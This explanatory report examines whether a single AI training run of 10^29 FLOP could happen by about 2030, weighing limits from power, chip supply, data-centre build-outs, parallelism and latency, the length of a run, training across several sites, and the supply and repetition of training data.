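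Companies can avoid much of the wait by generating power at the site. IFP, a US policy institute, says new power capacity is the main technological barrier to building 5 GW clusters in the US within five years, and recommends on-site generation as the most practical solution. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that developers also choose sites for access to power, favouring states such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory hurdles. It adds that distance from users hardly matters, because a model takes far longer to answer a request than the data takes to travel.

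Epoch AI has become less worried about electricity since 2024. Its *AI energy use* lists a December 2025 article arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. It also lists an April 2026 article concluding that even a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail data centre construction, though it could slow it. The 2024 ranking, which put power as the first limit, may no longer hold. If companies solve the power problem by spending money, chips become the limit instead.

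### Packaging and memory

Factories make chips from wafers, discs of silicon that each yield about 28 H100s. Wafers were not scarce in 2024. The 2 million H100s that analysts expected that year would have used only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

The shortages came later in the process, in packaging and memory. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and joined to it in a special packaging step. TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 by the end of 2024, and then by 60% a year through 2026. Makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold nearly all their output until 2026. Much of their growth came from converting capacity for ordinary memory, so AI chips competed with computers and other devices for the same factories.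 SK Hynix, the leading supplier, expected demand to grow 60% a year, while one analyst firm expected production to grow 45%.

From these plans, Epoch AI projected that production of AI chips would grow 30 to 100% a year. With new chips also getting 44% faster each year, new computing capacity would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year. In the median case, one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to training by 2030, enough for a run of 9×10^29 FLOP. If TSMC used all its most advanced production for AI, the limit would rise about tenfold.

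Actual growth has been near the middle of that range. *AI in 2030* puts it at 2.3x a year, and Epoch AI's more recent sales data show 2.6x. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that chip production is unlikely to prevent the largest runs from growing at current rates until 2030, if investment continues. They think a model could be trained by then with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute, or 2×10^30 FLOP, which is about twice Epoch AI's median.

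In the study's median case, a developer could get 100 million H100-equivalents but not the electricity to run them. With the expected improvement in efficiency, those chips would need about 42 GW, close to the top of the study's range for available power.

Epoch AI thought that the supply of electricity would be easier to expand than the supply of chips, because the energy industry has many suppliers and has added 100 GW before. Only a handful of companies make advanced chips, and a new factory needs large investments and very specialised workers. In China, chips are the scarcer input. Chinese providers installed more than 1,000 GW of generating capacity in a decade, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the largest US site.

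### What companies have built

Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres with satellite images and building permits. It measures their IT power, the power used by the computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50% to that. The table lists the five largest sites in November 2026, with Epoch AI's June 2026 schedule for each and the size of the training run it could complete in 90 days at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

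| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | June schedule | 90-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1.1 million by July | 9×10^27 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 820,000 by June | 5×10^27 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1 million by November | 6×10^27 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1 million by October | 5×10^27 |
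| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 740,000 by June | 5×10^27 |

Colossus 2 could therefore do a run about nine times the size of GPT-6 Astra's if its owner used the whole site. All five sites together could do 3×10^28 FLOP in 90 days, a little under a third of 10^29.

The power estimates for individual sites are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. On 6 November it ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Epoch AI has since raised the Colossus 2 figure in its database by 300 MW.

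Short-term plans have been fairly reliable. Four of the five sites reached the capacity in the June schedule, and Colossus 2 went well past it. Prometheus is behind. A sixth site, QTS Cedar Rapids, was due to reach 990,000 H100-equivalents in mid-November and is not yet among the five largest.

Plans for several years ahead deserve more caution. OpenAI's Stargate programme is now a group of sites with a target of 10 GW. Quartz (2026) reported that it had about 7 GW of planned capacity, and Epoch AI projected in April 2026 that the US sites would exceed 9 GW by 2029. When Epoch AI made that projection, 0.3 GW was operating, all of it in Abilene. Abilene has since grown to more than 0.8 GW of IT power, but most of the programme is still under construction or only planned.

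### Whether the next sites will be large enough

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled every ten. Computing capacity grows faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. Both rates rest on about two years of data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers a longer period and found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. Its dataset of over 500 systems covers perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's capacity.

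A single site would need about 16 million H100-equivalents to do 10^29 FLOP in 90 days at 8-bit precision. That is eleven times the capacity of Colossus 2, or almost three and a half doublings. Some site would reach that capacity in late 2028 if capacity doubles every seven months, or in mid-2029 if it doubles every nine.

But the sites under construction don't keep up with the faster trend. The largest by computing capacity in the June schedule is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, when the seven-month trend would give nearly 6 million. Hyperion could do 2.3×10^28 FLOP in 90 days. The largest by power is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, when the ten-month trend would give over 4 GW. Epoch AI counts a planned site only after construction has started, and the largest sites have gone from empty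 land to operation in under two years, so others could still appear. But there is little sign yet of a single site that could, before 2029, do a 10^29 FLOP run in three months.

Combining several sites would bring a developer closer to the power needed. OpenAI uses Fairwater Wisconsin, which it shares with Microsoft, and the Stargate site in New Mexico, which should reach 1,750 MW in 2028. Including power for cooling, the two sites would have about 5 GW, nearly as much as the 2024 study allowed for a seven-month run of 2×10^29 FLOP. OpenAI would have to devote both sites entirely to the run and make it work across about 2,000 kilometres.

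The total supply of power for AI also looks better than it did in 2024. The study projected 30 GW for AI in the US by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres worldwide already had about 30 GW by the end of 2025. The 99 sites in its database, most of them in the US, have 20.4 GW including cooling. In September 2026, when the database had 86 sites, it covered only about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. EPRI and Epoch AI expect that the US could have more than 50 GW by 2030. They estimated that the US had only 5 GW when they wrote, which is hard to reconcile with 30 GW worldwide unless the two figures count different things.

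If the US reaches 50 GW, a 90-day run of 10^29 FLOP would take about 7 GW, or 14% of that capacity, on the study's assumptions about efficiency. That is below the 26% that Epoch AI thought one run could get, but *AI in 2030* estimates that frontier runs have been using about 2.5% of installed capacity. At that share, a run would have 1.25 GW and would reach less than 2×10^28 FLOP in 90 days. The forecast now depends more on the share a developer commits to one run than on the remaining uncertainty about power.

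### Data centres in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid the limits on land and electricity by putting data centres in space. Elon Musk predicted that within two to three years space would be the cheapest place to generate AI compute, and in early 2026 SpaceX applied for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, compared a 1 GW data centre on the ground with 8,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. Launching the satellites might cost only $2 billion if SpaceX's new rocket gets as cheap as expected. Free sunlight would save relatively little, because energy for a ground site costs about $0.6 billion a year, while the site itself costs $35 to 60 billion to build. The main obstacle is communication, because thousands of racks must constantly combine their results during training, and laser links between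 satellites carry about a thousandth as much data as the cables in a data centre. Van Berkel roughly estimates that training a frontier model in orbit would cost over 100 times more, and he considers even a ten-year horizon optimistic, though much faster lasers could narrow the gap. Answering users' requests in orbit is more promising, because a single satellite might handle each request alone. That could free capacity on the ground for training, but probably not on a large scale by 2030.

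### Why enough supply does not mean a run will happen

Estimates of supply can rule out a run, but they can't show that a developer will choose to do it. Epoch AI's 26% is the share that a developer could devote to one run if it prioritised that run. *AI in 2030* calls investment the largest uncertainty and says runs might stop growing at a few gigawatts because anything larger is too hard to organise by 2030.

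Epoch AI calculated in the study that the H100s due to ship in 2024 could support a run of 6×10^27 FLOP, if one developer got a quarter of them and trained for six months at 8-bit precision. Two years later, with far more and better chips available, the largest known runs are about 10^27 FLOP. Developers have stayed well below the physical limit throughout, so a 10^29 FLOP run could become possible by 2030 and still not happen for many years.

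## How far one run can be spread over machines and time

A developer with enough chips for 10^29 FLOP would still have to make them all work on one model at once. Parts of the calculation have to wait for other parts, so beyond some point extra chips mostly sit idle. An analysis from 2024 put that point at about 2×10^28 FLOP for a three-month run on H100s, a fifth of 10^29. Longer runs, larger batches and faster links between chips all raise the limit, together probably past 10^29 FLOP. Developers can't lengthen runs indefinitely, though, because a very long run ends up using outdated chips and algorithms.

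### Why extra chips stop helping

In each training step, the model reads a batch of text and the training algorithm computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust every parameter. The next batch has to wait until the algorithm has made the adjustment. Within a batch, a layer can't process a token until the previous layer has finished. Adding chips lets the developer split the work within each step into smaller pieces, but it doesn't remove either wait.

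Small pieces are inefficient because chips calculate much faster than they fetch data. In the time an H100 takes to move one byte to or from its memory, it can do about 300 multiplications and as many additions at 8-bit precision. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes d^3 multiplications but moves only 3d^2 numbers, so halving d cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight and the data movement by only four. Below about 900 rows, moving the data takes the H100 longer than the arithmetic. The links between chips are slower than the memory, so the problem is worse when data has to move between chips.

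### Four ways to divide the work

| Method | What each chip or group of chips handles | What it must send | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | part of the batch, with its own copy of the model | gradients for all parameters | once per batch |
| Pipeline parallelism | a few of the layers | intermediate results for each token | wherever one group's layers end |
| Tensor parallelism | a slice of each matrix of parameters | partial results | after every one or two multiplications |
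| Expert parallelism | some blocks of a mixture-of-experts model | intermediate results for the tokens sent to those blocks | in every layer |

Data parallelism communicates least often, but each additional copy of the model reduces every copy's share of the batch. In pipeline parallelism, the later chips are idle until the first results reach them. Developers reduce this idle time by feeding the batch through in small portions. With p groups of layers and m portions, chips in a simple schedule are idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. With 8 groups, that is 47% for 8 portions and 10% for 64. Newer schedules nearly eliminate the idle time, but they still need many portions.

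Tensor parallelism needs such frequent communication that developers have mostly used it only among chips joined by the fastest links, such as Nvidia's NVLink.

Large runs combine the methods because the number of chips is the product of the number of ways each method splits the work, while the traffic is closer to the sum. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, which used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 4,096 GPUs (64 × 8 × 8).

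### How large a batch can be

The batch size is the number of tokens the model processes before each adjustment. Larger batches would solve much of the problem, since they give every chip more to do per step and reduce the number of steps. But the gradient from a batch is only an estimate, like a poll, and past some size a larger sample hardly improves it. McCandlish and colleagues (2018) proposed that one step with batch size B lowers the loss by

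ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

where ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch and B_noise measures how much gradients vary between samples. For small B, doubling the batch nearly doubles the improvement. When B equals B_noise, the step already achieves half the maximum, and doubling B again raises that only to two thirds. This point is the critical batch size. *Power Lines* (2025) defines it in a way that is easier to measure, as the fewest tokens that can reach a given loss divided by the fewest steps that can.

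How fast the critical batch size grows matters a great deal for very large runs. The theoretical argument available in 2024 suggested that it grows as the cube root of model size. Later measurements are more encouraging. *Power Lines* found that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also found that tokens matter far more than model size. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that it also rises during training, so developers can start with small batches and enlarge them.

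Under the Chinchilla rule, a common guideline of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a dense model trained with 10^29 FLOP would have about 29 trillion parameters and use 580 trillion tokens. Extrapolating from *Power Lines* gives a critical batch size of about 600 million tokens for that run, while a similar law from Zhang and colleagues (2024) gives 150 to 200 million. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens. All of these laws come from much smaller models, so it is not surprising that the two estimates differ.

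### The limit near 2×10^28 FLOP

The most detailed analysis of these constraints is Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). They wrote a simulator that takes a training budget, infers the model's shape and batch size from scaling laws, and searches for the fastest way to divide the work among GPUs. They counted a run as efficient if utilisation stayed above 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

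The baseline was a three-month run on H100s in groups of eight, with NVLink inside each group and slower InfiniBand links between groups. It followed the Chinchilla rule and let batch size grow as the cube root of model size. Under these assumptions, training stayed efficient up to about 2×10^28 FLOP for dense models and 7×10^28 for mixture-of-experts models. The limit for dense models was slightly higher on the older A100, at 3×10^28, because arithmetic sped up more than memory and links did between the A100 and the H100.

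A limit appears because a larger model also needs more tokens, so total compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. Unless batches grow as fast as the dataset, the run needs more steps, and each step has to finish sooner. The developer has to use more chips per step and give each a smaller piece. If the hardware stays the same, the largest efficient run is roughly proportional to

(B × t / L)^2

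where B is the batch size, t the length of the run and L the number of layers.

The limit grows with the square of the run's length, so extending the run from three months to nine raises it ninefold, to about 1.8×10^29 FLOP for a dense model. By this formula, H100s could do a run of 10^29 FLOP efficiently in a little under seven months. Epoch AI's 2024 study concluded that 2×10^29 FLOP was feasible, but it allowed runs of up to nine months, which explains most of the apparent conflict with the limit for a three-month run.

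Beyond the limit, efficiency falls gradually. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's analysis, utilisation typically declines with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Together with their formula for the largest efficient cluster, this implies that a three-month run of 10^29 FLOP on H100s would need very roughly 30 to 50% more chips than with perfect scaling. That is a large extra expense for a run that already needs tens of millions of H100s, but not a physical barrier.

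### The latency wall

No number of chips can overcome latency, the minimum delay before a multiplication or a message finishes, however small it is. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed a delay of 9 microseconds for each multiplication and the communication that follows it. In their simplified model, each layer needs two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. With 120 layers, a step takes at least

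4 × 120 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 milliseconds

About 1.8 billion such steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per batch, the model could train on about 7×10^15 tokens, enough under the Chinchilla rule for a model of about 360 trillion parameters. That run would take about 2×10^31 FLOP, and a larger one could not finish in three months. Under the same assumptions, a run of 10^29 FLOP would have 54 milliseconds for each step, more than ten times the minimum.

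Epoch AI's 2024 study put the latency wall at 3×10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. This range includes the other estimate, but the two rest on quite different assumptions. The table compares the calculation above with Epoch AI's simplest case, in which all communication stays within groups of eight GPUs. The figure of 840 layers follows from Epoch AI's other numbers.

| Assumption | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Epoch AI | Effect on the limit |
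|---|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 3 months | 9 months | 9 times higher |
| Batch size | 4 million tokens | 60 million tokens | 225 times higher |
| Minimum delay per layer | 36 microseconds | 120 microseconds | 11 times lower |
| Layers | 120 | about 840 | 49 times lower |

The net effect is a limit about four times higher, or 6×10^31 FLOP, so the fairly close agreement is partly luck. When Epoch AI included messages between groups of GPUs, which pass through several switches, the delay rose to about 400 microseconds per layer and the limit fell to 7×10^30 FLOP. Connecting the groups directly would avoid much of this delay but need far more cabling. Letting batches grow as the cube root of model size gave the final range. Even the bottom of that range is 30 times larger than 10^29 FLOP, so latency is very unlikely to prevent the run.

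### What has changed since 2024

The new evidence on batch size probably matters most. When Epoch AI put Zhang and colleagues' batch-size law into the simulator, the efficient limit for three-month runs rose from 2×10^28 to about 3×10^30 FLOP, with no change in hardware. If that law holds at large scale, a run of 10^29 FLOP is well within the efficient range.

Hardware has also changed since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that NVLink joined 8 GPUs. Current racks join 72. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes sites built from such racks, with 800 gigabits per second between GPUs in different racks and hundreds of thousands of GPUs on a single network. The simulator didn't cover racks of 72, but in a hypothetical system where NVLink joined any number of H100s, the limit rose to 4×10^29 FLOP for dense models and 7×10^29 for mixture-of-experts models. The limit for racks of 72 should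 fall between the baseline and these figures.

Faster chips make a run harder to spread across machines, as the comparison of the A100 and H100 showed. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit precision speeds up a Rubin GPU's arithmetic 4.4 times but only halves the size of each number it sends, so its links become about 2.2 times slower relative to its arithmetic. Developers are likely to reduce precision further. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that the company has already pretrained a 550-billion-parameter model at 4-bit precision.

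Reasoning models add a complication that neither analysis covers. During RL, developers can spread the writing of attempts over many loosely connected machines, which makes this work easier to scale than pretraining, but the model must write each chain of thought one token at a time. At 100 tokens per second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 17 minutes, and if every round of learning had to wait for the last attempt to finish, a 90-day run would have time for fewer than 8,000 rounds. Developers can partly overlap the rounds, but the model then learns from attempts written by a slightly outdated version of itself.

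Theory of this kind is useful for identifying which quantities matter and for ruling out runs that exceed the limits by several orders of magnitude. It can't determine whether the efficient limit is 5×10^28 or 5×10^29 FLOP, because the answer depends on the squares of quantities that outsiders know poorly. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that their simple formulas are uncertain by one to two orders of magnitude. Testing the limit directly would take millions of GPUs.

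Their model is also optimistic because it assumes that chips never fail. They consider failures in clusters of a million GPUs "likely manageable", but failures at scale were the top issue for OpenAI's largest 2025 model, according to the account quoted in *GPT 4.5*.

### Why runs should not last longer than about nine months

Longer runs need fewer chips and ease the network limits, but a run mostly commits the developer to the algorithms and chips available when it starts. If a developer trains for two years, a competitor who starts a year later can use better algorithms and chips and may finish with a better model.

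Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35x a year, which makes about 4x together. Suppose a developer has fixed the release date and is choosing when to start. A run of T years gets T years of computing, but with technology that is T years old at release. Its value is proportional to

T × 4.05^(−T)

This is greatest at T = 1/ln(4.05) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of the longest sensible run.

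| Length of run | Value compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

The curve is flat near the top, so extending a run from six months to nine gains very little. A developer who wants to free up its chips or learn from the result sooner has good reason to stop well before nine months. The best length also depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI estimates at 2x to 6x a year. At 6x, the best length is less than six months. If AI speeds up research on algorithms, very long runs will become even less attractive.

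Epoch AI estimated when developers would reach the limit by fitting a trend to 38 of the largest language models since 2020. Training time grew about 1.4x a year, and at that rate it would reach 8.6 months in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If total compute has been growing 5x a year and training runs stop getting longer, growth would fall to about 3.6x a year. Training time's share of all scaling since 2018 suggests a larger drop, to 2.9x. Starting from the high guess of 1.3×10^27 FLOP for mid-2026, a slowdown to 3.6x in mid-2027 would delay the first 10^29 FLOP run by about five months, to August 2029.

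The loss matters more if growth is already slower. At 3x a year, losing the contribution from longer runs would cut growth to 2.1x and delay the date from mid-2030 to autumn 2031. However, if frontier runs have already settled at around two months, as some reports suggest, recent growth already reflects the loss, so it would not cause a further drop. Epoch AI separately forecasts a gentler change, with run length still growing 10 to 20% a year through 2030.

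### Training across distant sites

A developer that splits a run between sites to get enough power would use data parallelism between them, because this method needs only one exchange per batch. Tensor and expert parallelism have to stay within a site.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an example with 23 sites near existing gas plants in the eastern US, joined by 4,800 km of fibre and using 10 GW in total. In about 100 days, the sites would train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens, using about 5×10^28 FLOP. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run would have 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.

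Epoch AI wanted each exchange of gradients to take less than 250 milliseconds, to add at most 5% to the training time. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the fibre. Sending the gradients takes most of the remaining time and requires links of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Laying the fibre and buying the switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. A run of 10^29 FLOP in the same time would need roughly 9 petabits per second if parameters and tokens both grew by a factor of 1.4, which still seems affordable.

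This example depends heavily on the batch size. With DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, each step would last 0.27 seconds, and the exchange would take nearly as long as the training. More bandwidth would shorten the exchange, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time would still add 9% to each step unless the sites could calculate and communicate at the same time.

NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, first at one site in Chicago and then split between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run kept 96% of the single-site speed, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%. This shows that distance itself need not slow training much, though a run of 10^29 FLOP would use hundreds of times more chips.

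Developers already train frontier models on more than one cluster. The technical notes *multicluster training* quote Google as saying it trained Gemini across multiple sites, and report that OpenAI confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5. The sites may have been close together. SemiAnalysis describes a group of Google data centres around Council Bluffs, Iowa, that are mostly about 15 miles apart.

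Microsoft is attempting something larger. It has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire puts roughly 700 miles apart. A manager quoted in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". *Infinite scale* doesn't name a model trained this way. Microsoft has said its network between sites carries up to 400 terabits per second, about a fifteenth of what Epoch AI's example needs on each link. If all that capacity were available between two sites, sending the 16-bit gradients of a 10-trillion-parameter model would take 0.4 seconds, which is tolerable if each training step takes several seconds.

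Exchanging updates less often would reduce the need for bandwidth much further. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), each group of machines trains separately for several steps before sharing its updates. With machines in different regions, the method ran about as fast as it did at a single site, while ordinary data parallelism became more than 10 to 20 times slower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test in which a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and matched single-site training on standard benchmarks. The method also relaxes the strict sequence of steps that the latency wall assumes. It may reduce quality in models a thousand times larger, but there is no good evidence on this yet.

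Epoch AI finds that projects training models over the ordinary internet are growing about 20x a year but are unlikely to gather as much compute as frontier developers this decade.

Developers still prefer a single campus when they can get one. Every long link adds a point of failure, and each extra location can bring another local authority and grid operator to deal with. A single campus can also run any future training method, including ones that need constant communication. Epoch AI expects developers to spread out only when they have no better way to get power, and to prefer several sites when a run needs more than 10 GW. A three-month run of 10^29 FLOP on Rubin GPUs at 8-bit would need less than 10 GW, so a few very large sites seem more likely than dozens of small ones.

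## Whether there is enough training data

A larger model needs more training data, and a run of 10^29 FLOP would ideally use about 600 to 2,000 trillion tokens. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed by mid-2025 held about 40 trillion. The world probably has a few hundred trillion tokens of usable data, so the run would have to repeat its data or use data generated by other models. In small models, three or four passes over the same text do little harm. A shortage of data would therefore make a 10^29 FLOP run less efficient but probably wouldn't prevent it.

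### How researchers measure the best ratio

Under the 6ND rule, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. A model that is too small can't represent all the patterns in the text, and one that is too large is trained on too little text to make use of its parameters. Compute-optimal training uses the combination of model size and token count that gives the lowest loss.

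The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which used three methods to find the best model size for a given amount of compute. All three gave similar results. One was to train models of many sizes at each of nine compute levels, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP. At each level, the loss fell and then rose as model size increased, and the size with the lowest loss was the best. As a test, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which was four times as large and had used the same compute.

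Meta repeated the exercise with its own data for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* extrapolates to a best size of 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Differences in data may explain part of the gap, since *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites a finding that better data lowers the best ratio. Meta also found that the loss curves get flatter around their lowest points as compute grows, so missing the best ratio by a little hurts performance less in a large run.

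Mixture-of-experts models need more tokens per active parameter than dense models do. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 98% of their experts inactive. At a given compute budget, the best sparse model reached a lower loss than the best dense one, and it had more total parameters but fewer active ones, which left compute for more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern. *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis from May 2025, estimates from the charts of Abnar and colleagues that the ratio of tokens to active parameters is about 3 times the dense ratio at 8x sparsity and 6 times at around 30x. Multiplying Llama 3's ratio of 40 tokens per parameter by these gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

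The last two figures are the least certain because they combine studies that used different data, and because the sparse models took at most 10^21 FLOP to train, a hundred-millionth of 10^29.

### What 10^29 FLOP asks for

If r is the number of tokens per active parameter, the 6ND rule gives the best number of training tokens as

D = √(C × r / 6)

| Design | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens |
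|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Chinchilla ratio | 20 | 29 trillion | 29 trillion | 580 trillion |
| Dense, Llama 3 ratio | 40 | 20 trillion | 20 trillion | 820 trillion |
| 8x sparsity | 120 | 12 trillion | 94 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| 30x sparsity | 240 | 8.3 trillion | 250 trillion | 2,000 trillion |

The table assumes that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same at larger scales. Under Meta's fitted law, the ratio rises slowly with scale, so the dense model would use about 1,100 trillion tokens.

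A very sparse model could make good use of the 2,000 trillion tokens in the last row, but developers don't have to build one. Sparse models get more out of the same compute when data is plentiful. A developer short of data can choose a denser model and give up some of that gain.

### How much data there is

One projection of frontier models through 2031 assumes 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. The top of that range is 100 times the first projection's figure, but the two figures measure different things.

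Epoch AI started from the indexed web, which it put at about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates. It added about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, at 22 tokens per image or second, which contribute another 400 trillion or so. Audio adds at most 100 trillion. The high end of the range uses much larger values:

- 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video make 6 quadrillion.
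- The stock doubles by 2030, to 12 quadrillion.
- Filtering for quality removes 80%, which leaves 2.4 quadrillion.
- Ten passes over what is left make about 20 quadrillion, after rounding down.

So the 20 quadrillion figure includes every repetition, while the 200 trillion figure counts each token once. Applying the same steps to Epoch AI's central values almost removes the disagreement. Text, images and video total about 900 trillion tokens. If all three grow by half by 2030, as Epoch AI expects for the web, and filtering removes 80%, about 280 trillion unique tokens remain.

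The supply of training data depends as much on how strictly web text is filtered as on how much of it exists. Among public datasets, FineWeb's filters removed about 85% of its tokens, and DCLM-Baseline's left 2.4% of a raw collection of 280 trillion. Applied to 500 trillion tokens of web text, the first set of filters would leave 75 trillion and the second 12 trillion. A developer short of data could relax its filters, which may be better than repeating a small, clean dataset many times. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that one pass over the unfiltered collection beat 32 passes over the filtered one, though they expect a compromise between the two to beat both.

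Waiting for more web text to accumulate won't help much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold each year.

Training on video may not help a model much with research. Epoch AI notes that there is little work on whether learning from one kind of data improves performance on another. Code seems to transfer better. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which adding Python code to scarce English text could double the effective amount of data, even for tasks in ordinary language.

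Private data is the largest untapped source. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of text, including private data, could be as high as 3,000 trillion tokens, but most of that is messages and documents that developers have no right to use. Developers can use some of what their own users write. If 100 million people each wrote 1,000 tokens a day to an AI, they would produce about 37 trillion tokens a year. Much of that would be repetitive, and some users would refuse permission, but code and corrections from skilled professionals could be far more useful per token than web pages.

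### What repetition costs

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, to find out what a repeated token is worth. A model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. The study concludes that up to four passes are nearly as good as new data, and *Slowdown After 2028* reads about five from one of its charts. The fitted formula for the effective amount of data is

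D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

where U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first. Four passes over 200 trillion tokens would be worth about 740 trillion new ones, not far short of what the dense Llama-style model in the table wants. Sixteen passes would be worth 2,100 trillion, and no number of passes could be worth more than 3,200 trillion.

The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition because it assumes that an extra pass never does harm. In practice, a model eventually starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the number of passes and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). They then used each formula to choose a model for 500 million unique tokens and 2×10^19 FLOP,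 and trained both. The model chosen with the new formula, with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, did clearly better than the one chosen with the older formula, with 950 million parameters and seven passes.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared runs on repeated data with runs on new data. Tokens in a second pass were worth 87 to 102% as much as new ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about five passes for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for one trained on 300. They also explain why studies have reached different conclusions about whether the best number of passes falls as models grow. It fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion when the dataset was fixed, but barely changed when the dataset grew along with the model. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across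 Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) cites another study in which the best number rose slightly with model size when tokens per parameter were held constant.

Repeating data harms sparse models after fewer passes than dense ones, which matters because very large runs are likely to use sparse models. Jha and colleagues found that eight passes over the same data did little harm to dense models with 80 million parameters, while sparse models with as many active parameters showed harm at four. The damage depended on total parameters. Sparse models still outperformed dense ones at 16 passes but had fallen behind by 32.

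Better training methods reduce the harm from repeating data. Lovelace and colleagues cut the penalty by about 70% with much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small. Jha and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and got sparse models to beat dense ones even beyond 64 passes, though no method fully matched new data. Kim and colleagues combined strong weight decay with averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, and estimated that this could match the usual approach with a fifth of the data. The estimate is for a dataset of 200 million tokens, but they also tested larger ones and expect the gain to persist. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion language models, which fill in many words at once instead of writing them in order, gain more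 from repeated data than standard models.

All these experiments are far smaller than a 10^29 FLOP run. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* worries that very large datasets already contain a lot of repetition, because they explain the same facts many times in different words. Another pass over 40 trillion tokens might then add less than another pass over 40 billion. Another commenter replies that a larger dataset also contains more examples of rare ideas, which a model may need to see several times before it learns them. Both points are plausible, and the published experiments are too small to settle the matter.

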